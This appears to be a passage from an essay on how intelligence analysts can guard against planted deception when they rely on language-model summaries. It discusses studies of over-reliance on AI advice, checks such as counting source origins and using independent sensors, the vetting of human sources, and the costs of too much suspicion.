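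There is little public evidence on intelligence analysts who use language models, so the nearest comparisons come from other professions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors failed to benefit from mostly good advice. An analyst facing a planted signal has the opposite problem, because someone may have deliberately caused the advice to be wrong.

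An AI's explanations of its output are an unreliable protection against deception. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Confidence scores do somewhat better. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that scores helped people judge when to trust a model, but that this alone didn't make their decisions more accurate. Deception weakens even that benefit, because a model's confidence depends on how closely the data resemble what it has learned to recognise, and a good fake resembles it very closely.

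A language model can also influence an analyst before the analyst has a conclusion to accept or reject. If the model proposes the hypotheses, the analyst may never think of one it omits, and other analysts using the same model may miss it too. Its orderly, confident prose can also make a weak argument seem well understood. Proposed remedies include marking which parts of a report came from AI, keeping the prompts, using several models, and assigning someone to argue against the draft. These precautions are reasonable, but they have not been tested as defences against deception.

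### Working practice and its evidence

Analysts can open the post, image or track behind an important sentence in a summary before relying on it. Many of the failures described earlier happened because a citation was genuine but didn't support the claim, as when Grok cited accurate news stories as proof that a fake video was real. No published trial measures how many planted signals this check would catch. Checking the originals would not have exposed the best fakes, which look convincing there too.

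**Analysts can count origins instead of citations.** In the naval case, this reduced 14 apparent sources to two. Failing to do this contributed to the mistaken belief that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Origins can be hard to trace, though, because copies often lose the link to their source.

**Analysts can ask what would be visible if a claim were true, then send an independent sensor to look.** This approach has the best record in real cases, such as when radar images exposed false warship tracks. It can also reveal what an adversary is hiding. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020) describes deep underground command posts outside Moscow that the Soviet Union had disguised as research facilities. A US Air Force group exposed them in the early 1980s by looking for anomalies and changes in ten years of satellite images, whereas a single image would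 probably have supported the cover story.

Stech and Elsässer also recommend ideas from R. V. Jones, a British wartime scientist. Analysts can compare the variation in data as well as the average, because faked activity may be more regular than real activity. They can provoke a reaction that a deceiver would also have to fake. In the naval case, a patrol aircraft could fly past the port to see whether warships respond.

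Analysts should record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice. The methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people disliked the most effective ones. Busy analysts may therefore write down a careless guess just to reach the AI's answer. They also can't form an independent view when the AI has selected all the evidence they see, so someone should sometimes start from the unfiltered data.

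An agency can measure its miss rate by inserting labelled fakes into a copy of its feed and counting how many end up in finished reports. If 6 of 30 get through, the measured miss rate is 20%, but the true rate for fakes of that kind could plausibly be from 8% to 39%. With 60 out of 300, the range narrows to about 16–25%. The test can't measure how the system would handle a new kind of fake. The agency also needs a reliable way to remove the fakes so that nobody acts on them.

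**Grave decisions need a slower review.** An unconfirmed AI summary, like an unsigned post, can justify sending a surveillance drone but not a strike. An attack on the port should wait until analysts have checked the original items, a second sensor has confirmed the finding, and someone who hasn't seen the AI's conclusion has reviewed the evidence. Such a rule seems not to have been tested in military use, and waiting is dangerous if the threat is real and close.

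### Human sources

An agent at the port could report how many ships are there. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Mulligan (2026) argues that AI makes such agents more valuable. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, imagines a country that generates ten fake phone calls for every real one of intelligence value. An agency that intercepted the calls would have their content but not know which were real. An agent might know that a certain call took place but not what the callers said, so the agency would need both the intercepts and the agent.

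The argument is plausible but speculative, and Mulligan acknowledges that human sources can use the same tools to lie. Someone with a credible job title can use a language model to invent a career's worth of secrets, with matching documents and photographs. Until now, convincing forgeries of that kind usually required help from an intelligence service. Human sources can also deceive without AI, as Curveball did. An agent is a useful check on technical data only if the agent has real access and didn't get the story from the same posts as everyone else.

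Mulligan suggests using AI to vet agents and cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory. The system would probably be less accurate in the field, where most of the people it flagged could be honest, just as most of the accounts flagged by a fake-account detector can be real. If 50 of an agency's 1,000 agents were fabricators and the system classified 80% of each group correctly, it would flag 40 fabricators and 190 honest agents.

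### The cost of too much suspicion

Suspicion of deception can do damage even when no deceiver is active. In 1941 Stalin dismissed accurate warnings of the coming German invasion, partly because he suspected that Britain wanted to draw him into the war. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, believed that Soviet deception was everywhere. The agency doubted the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko for years, and confined him for more than three of them, before accepting him as genuine. According to Bruce, this period also left senior officers in the CIA's operations directorate so tired of deception theories that, after Angleton's forced retirement, they resisted efforts to study actual deception.

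Deception is an attractive explanation because it can account for almost any evidence. An analyst can claim that the adversary is staging any ships that appear and hiding any that don't. The American analysts who decided that Iraq had built a temporary wall to fool satellites used this reasoning to protect a false story. Writing down the probabilities in advance makes this reasoning harder to use. If the radar had shown nine large ships in port, the chance of a staged build-up in the same table would have fallen from 22% to about 3%, assuming a 10% chance that the country could fake such an image with decoys.

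An agency that tests its filters on real past reports can also use those reports to measure excessive suspicion, by counting how many its analysts reject. If a test contained only planted fakes, analysts could get a perfect score by calling everything fake. Suspicion is a better reason to collect more evidence than to delete a report. If software removes every doubtful item before an analyst sees it, nobody can reconsider the item when better evidence arrives.

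A commander may have good reason to act on a warning that is probably false. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 500 units if the attack came. It is worth taking whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.2%. In the naval case, the radar image lowered that chance from 0.6% to 0.1%, which would seem to justify standing down. But if an attacker had a 10% chance of hiding seven of the ships from the radar, instead of the 5% in the table, the chance of an attack after the image would be 0.24%, and the precaution would still be worth taking. Because the decision depends on this uncertain estimate, the commander would do well to wait for a second radar pass before standing down.
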